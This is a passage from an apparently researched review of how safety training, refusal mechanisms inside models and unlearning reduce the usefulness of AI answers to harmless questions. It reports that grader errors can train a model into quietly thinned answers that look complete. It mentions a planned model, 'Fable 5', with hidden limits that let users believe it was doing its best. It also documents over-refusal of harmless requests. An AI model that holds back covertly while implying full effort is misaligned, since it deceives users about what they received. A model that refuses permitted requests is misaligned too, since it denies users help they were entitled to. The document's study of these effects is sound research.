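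Suppose a student asks why organophosphate pesticides break down faster in alkaline water. The question is harmless, but these pesticides are chemically related to nerve agents. A detailed answer that explains the reaction mechanism scores 0.9 for helpfulness but 0.6 for safety, because the grader is unsure whether so much detail is acceptable. A general answer that says only that alkaline conditions speed up the breakdown scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety.

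| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| General | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The general answer wins, so training makes general answers to such questions more likely. The detailed answer would win only if 0.9 × s were greater than 0.6, which means a safety score above 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. More generally, the detailed answer needs a safety score above

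(h of the general answer ÷ h of the detailed answer) × s of the general answer.

This threshold rises as the general answer becomes more helpful. If the general answer has a helpfulness of 0.8, the detailed one would need a safety score of about 0.89.

A grader can train the model to leave out detail even when it is right most of the time. Suppose it gives the detailed answer the correct score of 1.0 on some attempts and 0.2 on the others. The answer's average score passes 0.67 only if the grader gives it 1.0 on more than 58% of attempts, so a grader that is right 55% of the time would still have this effect.

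The model's answer can also include only part of the extra detail. Let d be the share it includes, from 0 for the general answer to 1 for the detailed one, and suppose both scores change linearly with d. The reward is then (0.6 + 0.3d) × (1 − 0.4d), which is highest at d = 0.25, where it is about 0.61. Training would therefore settle on an answer that keeps a quarter of the extra detail. To a user, this would look like a normal reply, with no sign of a refusal.

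The thinning comes from grader errors on harmless questions, not from multiplying the two scores. If the grader correctly classified the question as harmless and scored the detailed answer 1.0 for safety, that answer would win by 0.9 to 0.6. These errors are most likely when the question is close to a hazard. Misjudged requests also affect refusal training, but there the mistake usually produces a refusal that the user can see.

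Independent evidence on whether this happens in practice is mixed. *OpenSafeIntent* covers 115 tasks, each written in a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version, and scores 20 models on usefulness from 0 to 1, with unsafe replies counting as 0. GPT-5.4, which *OpenSafeIntent* describes as trained with safe completion, had the highest average, 0.56. When a model replied safely to both the benign and the dual-use version, the dual-use reply scored only 0.04 lower, which suggests that safe answers do not become much less useful when a request is ambiguous. But the automatic grader was too imprecise to settle this. In a check on one model's replies to benign prompts, the grader's helpfulness ratings differed from those of human raters by an average of 0.65 on a four-point scale, or about 0.22 on the scale from 0 to 1.

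Usefulness also varied with wording. *OpenSafeIntent* includes several paraphrases of every dual-use prompt. Among safe replies to paraphrases of the same question, the gap between the most and least useful averaged 0.15. It was 0.08 for GPT-5.4 and 0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of this gap is chance, since most of the models do not give the same reply twice, but we would also expect a gap if vocabulary affected how much a model says.

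A general answer also doesn't always earn a high safety score. The *OpenSafeIntent* grader rated 58% of high-level replies to dual-use prompts unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers, perhaps because models answer in general terms when a prompt is riskier. Only 19% of replies that turned the request into a safer task were rated unsafe. With such a grader, the general answer in the invented example might score well below 1.0, and the detailed answer could score higher overall. A model might also learn to withhold the answer by answering a different question from the one the user asked.

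The main objection to safe completion is that it makes omissions harder to notice. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive refusals, describes general, non-actionable replies as creating "an illusion of compliance". In RefusalBench, Weidener and colleagues found nine models that refused fewer than half of the dual-use biology prompts but gave only partial help on at least 10% of them. A refusal count would not include those partial answers.

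In OpenAI's fireworks example, GPT-5's safe completion openly declines to give specific figures, explains why, and offers a circuit template without numbers. The helpfulness score also rewards transparent refusals. But the published formula has no separate term for telling the user that something is missing, so a general answer that reads as complete could score just as well.

In a passage of *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic tells Claude to help as well as it can or make clear where it is not doing so. Claude may keep its reasons to itself, but it should not hold back on purpose while letting the user think it has done its best. Later the same year, Anthropic planned the hidden limits on Fable 5, which would have let users think the model was doing its best when it was holding back.

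### Damage that spreads beyond the topic

Safety training can also lower performance on questions unrelated to any hazard. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss in three reasoning models with 32 billion weights each, which other teams had built by training the same Qwen model to reason at length. Huang and colleagues then trained each model for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions. They tried two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each question with a short, fixed line of thinking and a flat refusal, while SafeChain uses a long chain of reasoning and a safe answer.

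The results below are for s1.1-32B, the paper's main model. AIME is a mathematics competition, GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, and MATH500 is a set of mathematics problems.

| s1.1-32B | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
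| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Average accuracy fell by 30.9 points with DirectRefusal and by 7.1 points with SafeChain. DirectRefusal left the model worse on GPQA than the original Qwen model was before its reasoning training. The other two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B, each lost about 15 points on GPQA with DirectRefusal. With SafeChain, they lost 1.0 and 8.1 points, respectively. LIMO became no safer with SafeChain, as its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

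These losses probably overstate what happens in commercial models. Huang and colleagues trained only on harmful questions, with no ordinary ones to keep other abilities in use. They also did all the safety training after the reasoning training, and the order matters, as the next section describes. AIME has only 30 questions, so the fall from 40% to 30% amounts to three questions.

The small loss on the DeepSeek model is a clue to the cause. A related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data, so its text resembled what this model would have written. Huang and colleagues suggested that safety data in a model's own style might do less damage. Xie and colleagues tested this by having the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before being trained on them. They kept the original when the rewrite ran too long or commented on the task instead of doing it.

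On a smaller model, s1.1-7B, the original DirectRefusal data cut average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%. The rewritten data cut it only to 48.7%, but the average safety score was 96.3%, compared with 99.5% for the original. On the 32-billion-weight model, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original data and to 60.1% with the rewritten data. Rewriting another dataset, STAR-1, helped much less. The 7-billion-weight model scored 40.7% with the original version and 44.1% with the rewritten one.

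Xie and colleagues also varied the share of rewritten examples in a training set of 600. As they increased it from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, and the model's answers to mathematics problems stayed closer to those it had given before safety training. Unfamiliar text therefore probably causes much of the loss, but not all of it, since rewriting never fully restored the model's original performance in the main experiments.

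Some of this loss comes from failures to answer rather than lost knowledge. After training on the original version of a third dataset, R1-ACT, the 7-billion-weight model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Random guessing would score about 10%. A model that had only forgotten the answers should still do about that well, so this one must often have failed to give a usable answer, perhaps because it refused or ran past the length limit. Better elicitation would show that some of the apparent knowledge loss is, in the terms used earlier, refusal or suppression.

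Sun and colleagues reduce the loss in a different way, by changing the training steps themselves. Each step moves the weights a little in some direction. Sun and colleagues compute one direction from safety examples, g_s, and another from reasoning examples, g_r. If the two conflict, a step that improves safety undoes some reasoning ability, and the loss at that step is roughly

−η⟨g_s, g_r⟩,

where η is the step size and the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is negative when the directions conflict. In that case, their method removes the conflicting part of the safety direction:

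new g_s = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ ÷ ‖g_r‖²) × g_r.

Suppose a model has only two weights, its reasoning direction is (1, 0), and its safety direction is (−0.5, 1). The inner product is −0.5. The corrected safety direction is (0, 1), which keeps the part that improves safety and drops the −0.5 that would worsen reasoning.

The method worked on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion weights. For the three smaller models, average scores on mathematics, coding and MMLU ended within 1.5 points of where they started. The correction explains only part of this result. Without it, the 7-billion-weight model scored 90.6% on MATH500 instead of 93.1%, a much smaller loss than DirectRefusal caused. Mixing ordinary reasoning problems into the training probably prevented much of the loss.

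The protection also has a gap that matters for chemistry, because the correction blocks only conflicts with the reasoning examples in the training mix, which were mathematics, code and general questions from several fields. Abilities that those examples do not exercise are unprotected. Scores on MMLU, which tests factual knowledge more than reasoning, fell by 3.1 points on the 14-billion-weight model and 1.3 points on the largest, but rose by 1.8 points on the 7-billion-weight model.

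If a model does worse on chemistry after safety training, it may have become cautious about the topic, or it may have become slightly worse at everything. Comparing chemistry with another subject can't distinguish these explanations, because general damage is uneven. s1.1-32B lost 43 points on MATH500 and 23 on GPQA after safety training with DirectRefusal, but 4 and 7 with SafeChain. Chemistry might therefore fall further than history simply because it needs more calculation.

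Small differences may also be noise. Kim and Kim tested three versions of the same safety data on each of their models, varying only how much of each reply they kept. Each model's MMLU scores varied by 6 to 7 points across the versions, and no version did best on both of the models they report. A five-point fall in chemistry after one training run is therefore weak evidence that the training affected chemistry in particular. A fairer test would compare chemistry with a subject that makes similar demands but is less related to weapons, such as physics, and would repeat the training several times. If chemistry fell by eight points and physics by seven, the topic could explain only about one point of the fall in chemistry.

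## What happens inside the model when a topic looks dangerous?

Test scores alone often cannot show whether a model has become cautious about chemistry or slightly worse at everything. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also read the numbers it computes while processing a question. Some of those numbers show how close the model is to refusing, even when it answers.

### The refusal direction

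A language model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers called the token's internal state, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. The state passes through a stack of layers, 32 in the same model, and each layer adds to it based on the state so far and the states of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into probabilities for the next token. Just before the model starts its reply, that state therefore carries information about the whole prompt and how the reply will begin.

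Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal depends largely on one direction in these states. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the states at the end of each prompt, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (average state on harmful prompts) − (average state on harmless prompts).

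This calculation is called difference-in-means. Chat models refuse nearly all the harmful prompts and answer nearly all the harmless ones, so r points from answering towards refusing. Each layer and token position gives its own version of r, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate prompts while changing little else. When they added r to a model's states, the model refused harmless requests, which shows that r influences refusal and is not merely correlated with it. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

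Researchers also use r as a gauge. They measure how closely a state h points the same way as r with the cosine similarity,

cos(h, r) = (h · r) ÷ (‖h‖ × ‖r‖),

which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose states had only two numbers, with an average of (5, 3) on refused prompts and (0, 3) on answered ones. Then r is (5, 0). A state of (0, 3) has a cosine of 0 with r, and a state of (5, 3) has a cosine of 0.86. A harmless question near a hazard might produce (1, 3), with a cosine of 0.32, which would mean that refusal is partly active.

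The cosine also depends on the rest of the state. A state of (1, 8) contains as much of r as (1, 3) does, but its cosine is 0.12. Cosines in real models are usually small, because a state with thousands of numbers represents much besides refusal. A cosine therefore means little until we compare it with those for clearly harmless and clearly harmful prompts in the same model and layer. *ALTSTEER* (2026) simplifies this by averaging the cosine over all layers and treating any positive average as a lean towards refusal.

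Later work found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts that a model might decline because they were harmful, incomplete or beyond its abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Pushing the model's internal states along any of them had almost the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The wording of the refusals differed, from citing a policy to asking for missing information to softer deflection. A chemistry question's high score along a refusal direction might therefore reflect a poorly specified question as well as a dangerous topic.

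Joad and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each state into a few active features out of many thousands. They found a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal, plus others specific to a style or subject. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applied the same tool to a small model and found that only one feature in the refusal direction produces the opening word of a refusal. It found no equivalent feature for wrong answers, and the features most associated with them reflected the topic or phrasing of the question. These associations don't establish cause, and the autoencoder came from an earlier version of the model, before instruction training. Still, the results suggest that refusal has a recognisable pattern inside a model and that a wrong answer may not.

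### A model can represent a request as harmless and still refuse it

A model can refuse a request without misjudging it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They recorded each model's internal state at the last word of the user's request and again at the end of the formatting tokens that follow it, just before the reply. At each point they compared the state for a new prompt with two averages, one from harmful prompts the model refused and one from harmless prompts it answered.

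When the models wrongly refused a harmless request, their internal state at the last word of the request was usually closer to the states for harmless prompts, but just before the reply it was closer to the states for refused ones. A simple classifier based on the earlier state labelled 100% of these requests as harmless in Llama 2, 91.6% in Qwen2 and 78.5% in Llama 3.

Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from the earlier states and a refusal direction from the later ones. On Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. To test whether the directions have different effects, they added a question to harmless requests that asked the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Pushing the states along the harmfulness direction made the model switch towards "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction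 generally left the answer at "No".

The switch is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model judges a request. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not affect that judgement, because "No" is also a way to refuse, so a push towards refusal might produce it anyway.

These results fit the idea that training teaches a model to react to vocabulary. Xue and colleagues found that when their model refused a harmless request, its internal state was closer to the states for wording it had learned to refuse than when it answered a request. A model could therefore represent a question about pesticides as harmless and still move towards refusing it because of a word in it.

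Technical questions may be harder to judge, though. The harmless requests in Zhao and colleagues' test came from XSTest, where the alarming word is usually a figure of speech, as in how to kill a computer process. Virology questions can look much more like hazardous ones inside a model, as *Mark, Don't Erase* showed with its 43% overlap, and the model may also misjudge whether they are harmful.

### Why multiple-choice questions avoid refusal

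The strongest evidence that a model can refuse a question it knows the answer to comes from hazardous questions. Epifantsev and colleagues, whose comparison of question formats appeared earlier, also examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to see why the models sometimes refused open-ended WMDP questions but answered the same questions in multiple-choice form. Llama refused in about 10% of its open-ended replies and Qwen in only 1.3%. The team sorted Llama's questions by how often it refused them in ten attempts: never, one to five times, or six or more times (the "usually refused" questions below).

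They first traced how each reply forms across the model's layers, using the tuned lens, a method that converts the state at each layer into a prediction of the next word. For open-ended questions, they tracked the probability of the word "I", which opened 99.5% of Llama's refusals and only 1.7% of its other replies. This probability rose gradually from about layer 11 to layer 25, and rose higher on questions the model usually refused.

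When the questions were multiple-choice, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, while the probability of "I" stayed near zero in every layer. Qwen showed the same pattern in later layers. The letter appeared between layers 22 and 25, and refusal built from layer 16 to 35. Both patterns held in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

The refusal direction gave a similar picture. Epifantsev and colleagues computed it by subtracting the average state on prompts the model answered from the average on prompts it refused, using a general collection of safety prompts. In Llama the measure was clearest at layer 11:

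| Prompts given to Llama-3.1-8B | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless controls | about 0.03 |
| Usually refused WMDP questions, in multiple-choice form | 0.035 to 0.038 |
| The same questions, in open-ended form | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Clearly harmful prompts | about 0.34 |

The open-ended questions were only about a quarter of the way from the harmless controls to the clearly harmful prompts, but the model refused them more than half the time. The cosine rose with refusal rate across the three groups of open-ended questions, from those the model never refused to those it usually refused. In multiple-choice form, all three groups were close to the harmless controls.

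The cosine could have dropped even if the refusal signal was just as strong, because a state that also carries information about letters and options would have a lower cosine with r even if it contained the same amount of r. But the tuned lens does not have this problem, and it also showed no sign of refusal.

Multiple-choice accuracy hardly differed between refused and unrefused questions. The number of refusals had no statistically significant correlation with correct answers, and in several subjects the model did as well or better on questions it usually refused as on those it never refused. A lack of knowledge therefore does not explain Llama's refusals. However, Epifantsev and colleagues had no helpful-only version of either model to compare with, so their test would not show whether safety training had removed some knowledge from all three groups equally.

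They also tested what causes the effect by disabling attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. Disabling the ten heads that contributed most to the answer letters lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised that of the refusal word from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling ten random heads in the same layers changed little. The answer-letter heads therefore suppress some refusal, but they cannot fully explain the effect because they sit in layers 24 to 31, and the refusal signal was already weak at layer 11.

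The instruction to reply with a single letter probably acts much earlier. It had the same effect in the system prompt as in the user's message. Telling the model only that the question was multiple-choice left the probability of the refusal word between 0.34 and 0.52.

The evidence from Qwen is much weaker. Its cosines were close to zero in both formats, though slightly higher for open-ended questions. It refused only 67 questions often enough to study, and disabling its letter heads did not bring refusals back. The result on the refusal direction therefore rests mainly on one 8-billion-parameter model.

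Other work shows a similar effect of format outside weapons topics. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to judge whether texts were offensive, using prompts that varied in how strictly they demanded an answer. Models tended to refuse more when the prompt did not force an answer. With the loosest prompts, Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time and Gemma 2 9B refused 40%. Strictness made almost no difference when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. This suggests that a strict answer format suppresses refusal only where the topic would have triggered one.

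### Refusing out of ignorance and refusing for safety

A model may also refuse because it does not know the answer. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether these refusals work differently inside the model from safety refusals. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In one set, one prompt might ask for the phone number of an invented person, which the model cannot know, and another for that of a real private person, which it should not give out. The other two prompts replace the person with someone or something the model can safely answer about.

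For both knowledge refusals and safety refusals, Son and colleagues subtracted the model's states on the answerable prompts from its states on the refused ones. In six models, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest, which was between a quarter and halfway through the network. They separated clearly only in the final layers, where knowledge refusals were associated with words about availability and uncertainty, such as "presently", and safety refusals with words like "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then settles on the reason.

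A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals 80% to 86% of the time, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals only 58% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An evaluator who finds the refusal direction active on a chemistry question therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the model refuses out of caution or because it lacks the answer. The model's stated reason is not a reliable guide either, because it forms after the decision to refuse.

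Because the two refusals share so much, training one can affect the other. To prepare their models, Son and colleagues used two kinds of training. Safety tuning taught a model to refuse unsafe requests, and knowledge tuning taught it to decline questions it could not answer, without adding any facts. The order mattered a great deal. The table shows Llama-3-8B on MMLU, on the general-knowledge quiz TriviaQA and on the harmless questions in XSTest:

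| Llama-3-8B | MMLU | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: wrong | TriviaQA: refused | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either | 62.9% | 63.1% | 19.8% | 17.2% | 26.4% |
| Knowledge tuning, then safety tuning | 61.8% | 57.5% | 12.0% | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Safety tuning, then knowledge tuning | 46.6% | 42.2% | 8.3% | 49.5% | 74.8% |

Safety tuning before knowledge tuning lowered the model's scores by 21 points on TriviaQA and 16 on MMLU. It also lowered MMLU scores by 7.5 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 11 on Gemma-2-9B. Son and colleagues suggest that this order makes the model more reluctant to respond at all before knowledge tuning can teach it to be selective.

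On TriviaQA, the models gave fewer correct answers because they refused more questions. Llama got 76% of the questions it attempted right before the training and 84% afterwards, and the other two models also became more accurate on the questions they attempted. The fall on MMLU is harder to interpret because Son and colleagues do not report how many of those questions the models refused.

The effect of training order seems to depend on what the later stage teaches. Knowledge tuning added more refusals to a model that already refused readily, while the safety tuning that came last in Son and colleagues' better sequence used data designed to avoid unnecessary refusals. These results do not mean that safety training should always come last. Huang and colleagues also did it last, and their reasoning models, described in the previous section, lost up to 31 points.

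### Strengthening refusal can lower harmless scores

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) strengthened refusal directly inside Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They found a feature that drives refusal, held it at a fixed high value while the model answered, and measured the model's performance on ordinary questions.

| Phi-3 Mini | Harmless WildGuard prompts refused | MMLU | Grade-school maths |
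|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Refusal feature held at 10 | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Refusal feature held at 12 | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the model was attempting the questions and getting more of them wrong. Accuracy fell in every broad area of MMLU, including subjects unrelated to danger. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of change lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 59.1%.

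Strengthening Phi-3 Mini's refusal feature lowered its accuracy, but refusal itself may not be the cause. When O'Brien and colleagues strengthened a feature that makes the model talk about philosophy, accuracy fell as much or more. In one reply, the altered model credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Holding any feature at an unnaturally high value may disrupt the model's computation. The errors fit this explanation. On MMLU, the model with the stronger refusal feature chose option C far more often than any other option, which lowers the score without removing any knowledge.

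Later methods have increased refusals with much less damage to capability. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested several ways of adjusting a model while it runs, including steering it towards refusal. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by 10 to 18 percentage points, but scores on MMLU and grade-school maths barely changed. The study's own lightweight methods lowered performance on coding and software tool use, by amounts that varied between training runs.

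*C-ΔΘ* (2026) changed only the weights that matter most for refusal. On Llama-3.2-1B, it strengthened refusal in five categories of harm, one at a time. Each time, the MMLU score rose, from 34.2% to between 35.6% and 39.2%, and maths scores stayed within two points of the original. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.4% to between 3.4% and 11.4%. Guessing alone would score 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, so a score of 34.2% means that the model knew only about 12% of the answers and had little knowledge to lose. However, *C-ΔΘ* reports similar results on larger models.

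A model can refuse more harmless requests without scoring worse on harmless tests. But a multiple-choice test such as MMLU would not show whether the model had also started giving shorter or vaguer written explanations.

### Refusal features that are active while a model answers

DeLeeuw (2026), in *BioRefusalAudit*, compared what small models say about biology with what their internal features are doing. The project took one weekend and covered five models, but looked inside only two, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. Judge models labelled each reply as complying, refusing, hedging, partly answering or evading. DeLeeuw then summarised the internal features in five categories, which included refusal, hedging and vocabulary associated with hazards. The divergence score D compares the two:

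D = 1 − cos(f, f*),

where f is the summary of the model's actual features and f* is the summary we would expect from the label of its reply. A low D means that the reply and the internal features match.

The replies varied widely between models. On 75 prompts that described categories of request, Gemma 2 never refused, but it hedged on all 22 that came close to a hazard and on 30% of the benign ones. Llama 3.2 1B refused 30% of the benign prompts and 91% of those close to a hazard. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Phi-3 Mini refused more than 80% of both. When DeLeeuw gave Gemma 2 more explicit questions, it stopped hedging, refused 16% of the benign questions and answered the rest. The hedging in the first test was therefore partly due to how DeLeeuw had written the prompts.

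In 82 out of 100 cases, Gemma 2 complied with an explicit, benign biology question while its refusal features were active. DeLeeuw suggests that the features may detect biology in general rather than hazards.

I don't think the audit shows that refusal was partly active on harmless biology in particular. Gemma 2 answered 84 of 100 benign questions, 76 of 100 dual-use questions and 33 of 100 questions close to a hazard. The audit recorded active refusal features in 82, 76 and 33 of those answers, respectively. The features seem to have been active in almost every answer in all three groups. If the threshold for counting a feature as active was too low, the numbers would look the same, and the audit had no questions on unrelated topics such as cookery or history to rule this out. DeLeeuw also chose the features by a statistical comparison, and many turned out to represent general technical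 vocabulary.

The score D also has problems. When DeLeeuw fitted the expected values on a different set of prompts, benign and hazardous prompts swapped places on the scale. On Gemma 4, D averaged 0.896 for compliant replies and 0.249 for refusals, with no overlap. DeLeeuw presents this separation as the clearest sign that the method works, but D varied by only about 0.001 among the compliant replies and 0.004 among the refusals. If the model's features were almost the same for every prompt, the label alone would determine D and produce this pattern. The audit's general idea of comparing a reply with the internal state behind it is still useful.

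### Can partial activation make an answer thinner?

The refusal signal varies in strength. Llama's cosines were higher for questions it refused more often, but even those it usually refused were far below clearly harmful ones. A harmless chemistry question could therefore raise the signal somewhat without causing a refusal. Whether this would also make the answer less detailed depends on how the signal works during the reply.

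The refusal signal may matter mainly at the start of a reply. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that the causal effect of the refusal direction ran through one feature that produces the opening word. If that holds more widely, a signal too weak to produce a refusing first word might have no further effect, and the model would answer in full. Alternatively, the signal may stay partly active throughout the reply and make cautious wording slightly more likely at every step. The answer would then omit details such as a reagent or a temperature, without any sentence that looks like a refusal.

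*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) comes close to testing whether refusal features also thin the answers a model still gives. It raised 250 refusal features in Gemma-2-9B to the levels they normally reach on refused prompts, a gentler change than forcing one feature far above its usual range. The model then refused 8 of 50 ordinary questions, writing in one reply, "I cannot provide specific instructions on how to learn Spanish". Raising randomly chosen features by a similar amount caused no refusals in 150 trials, so the effect was specific to the refusal features. The other 42 answers may have become thinner, but a count of refusals cannot detect that.

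A direct test would be to count the required points in each of those answers before and after the change, and to raise unrelated features by the same amount as a control. O'Brien and colleagues' philosophy feature shows why the control is necessary. None of the experiments described here did both. Partial activation is a plausible cause of thin answers to harmless questions, but the evidence is still indirect.

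## What happens to nearby harmless knowledge when hazardous knowledge is removed?

Safety training mostly changes how readily a model uses its knowledge. Unlearning and data filtering target the knowledge itself, so if a harmless answer gets worse afterwards, the model may have lost the knowledge behind it. The size of this side effect depends on how cleanly a method can separate, for instance, how to make a virus more dangerous from introductory virology.

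### How unlearning scrambles a topic

The best-known method for unlearning hazardous knowledge comes from the paper that introduced WMDP. Li and colleagues called it CUT in the first version of the paper, then simplified it and renamed it RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning).

RMU needs two collections of text, a forget set that represents the hazardous field and a retain set that represents what the model should keep. For biology, the forget set consisted of the PubMed papers behind the WMDP questions. For cybersecurity, it consisted of GitHub passages that a language model had rated at least 9 out of 10 for detailed offensive content. RMU never trains on the WMDP questions, because Li and colleagues wanted a method that could remove knowledge of a whole field by training on samples of its literature.

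The method works on the model's internal states at one chosen layer. For each token t of hazardous text, the forget loss measures how far the state is from a fixed target:

L_forget = average over tokens of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖².

Here M_updated(t) is the state in the model being trained, u is a random direction, and c sets how far along that direction the target lies. Training pulls the states for hazardous text towards this meaningless target until they are so large that later layers can no longer process them. CUT had pulled them in the direction of a novice's understanding, but further tests showed that its effect came from the size of the states, so RMU uses a random direction.

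The retain loss measures how far the states for harmless text have drifted from those in an untouched copy of the model, M_frozen:

L_retain = average over tokens of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖².

Training minimises a weighted sum of the two,

L = L_forget + α·L_retain,

where α sets how heavily drift on harmless text counts. Li and colleagues used values from 350 to 1,600 and changed the weights of only three neighbouring layers.

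The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of general Wikipedia articles. The two losses protect introductory virology only if the retain text has enough of it. To see what can go wrong, suppose the chosen layer responds to two features of a text, whether it is about viruses (v) and whether it contains hazardous technical detail (h). Training moves the layer's state the fraction a·v + b·h of the way to the meaningless target, and it can adjust a and b, which both start at zero.

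| Text | v | h | Share of the way to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous paper, in the forget set | 1 | 1 | a + b, which training pushes to 1 |
| Wikipedia article about castles, in the retain set | 0 | 0 | 0, whatever a and b are |
| Introductory virology, in neither set | 1 | 0 | a |

Suppose a model has one feature for general virology and another for hazardous virology, and unlearning scrambles text containing them by amounts a and b. Any a and b that add up to 1 satisfy both the forget loss and the retain loss. Hazardous papers contain both features equally, so training raises a and b together until each is 0.5, which leaves introductory virology half scrambled. If the retain set included introductory virology, only a = 0 and b = 1 would bring the total loss to zero, and the harmless material would survive. But if the model used one shared feature for both kinds of text, no retain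 set could separate them, and α, the weight on the retain loss, would only determine how much of each is lost.

The main question about collateral damage is whether real virology is more like the first case or the second. *Mark, Don't Erase* found partial overlap between ordinary virology questions and hazardous ones, which suggests that virology falls somewhere in between. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises existing methods of this kind for disturbing a model's states without regard to which features they contain. It proposes a selective version for knowledge that the model stores in overlapping representations.

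Li and colleagues tried to protect nearby subjects by building retain sets of general biology papers and ordinary computing text. But RMU worked better with text unlike the forget set, because training on similar text tended to restore the knowledge the model was supposed to forget. The biology papers might not have preserved much virology knowledge anyway, since Li and colleagues had used keywords to exclude the topics of the hazardous questions.

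### What RMU removed in 2024

The figures below are for RMU and come from the revised version of the paper. All three models date from 2023 and are weak by current standards. Each entry gives accuracy before and after unlearning, and random guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
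| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Unlearning reduced scores on hazardous questions to close to chance, while the MMLU average fell by only one or two points. Scores in college biology and computer science mostly held up, but those in virology and computer security dropped sharply. After correcting for guessing, Zephyr's virology score fell from about 37% to about 1%, and its computer security score fell from 53% to 27%.

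Zephyr's losses in those two subjects would lower an equally weighted average by only 0.8 points, so the average hid them almost completely. *ICCU* (2026), a newer unlearning method, still checks for collateral damage with a single MMLU score pooled over every subject.

RMU was still much more precise than three other unlearning methods, which lowered Zephyr's overall MMLU score by 7 to 17 points and left its WMDP biology score between 44% and 60%. Li and colleagues also used RMU to unlearn school and college physics, and the related mathematics scores changed little. Physics and mathematics draw on each other, so a model can apparently keep one subject after unlearning a related one if the two are distinct enough. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, for reasons explained in the next section.

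### Knowledge holes

MMLU can show that a subject has fallen, but it covers only the subjects and questions somebody chose in advance. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, generated new questions to look for damage elsewhere. They define a knowledge hole as a prompt that meets four conditions:

- it is a valid, well-formed question;
- the original model answers it well;
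- the unlearned model answers it badly;
- the forget set does not contain the information needed to answer it.

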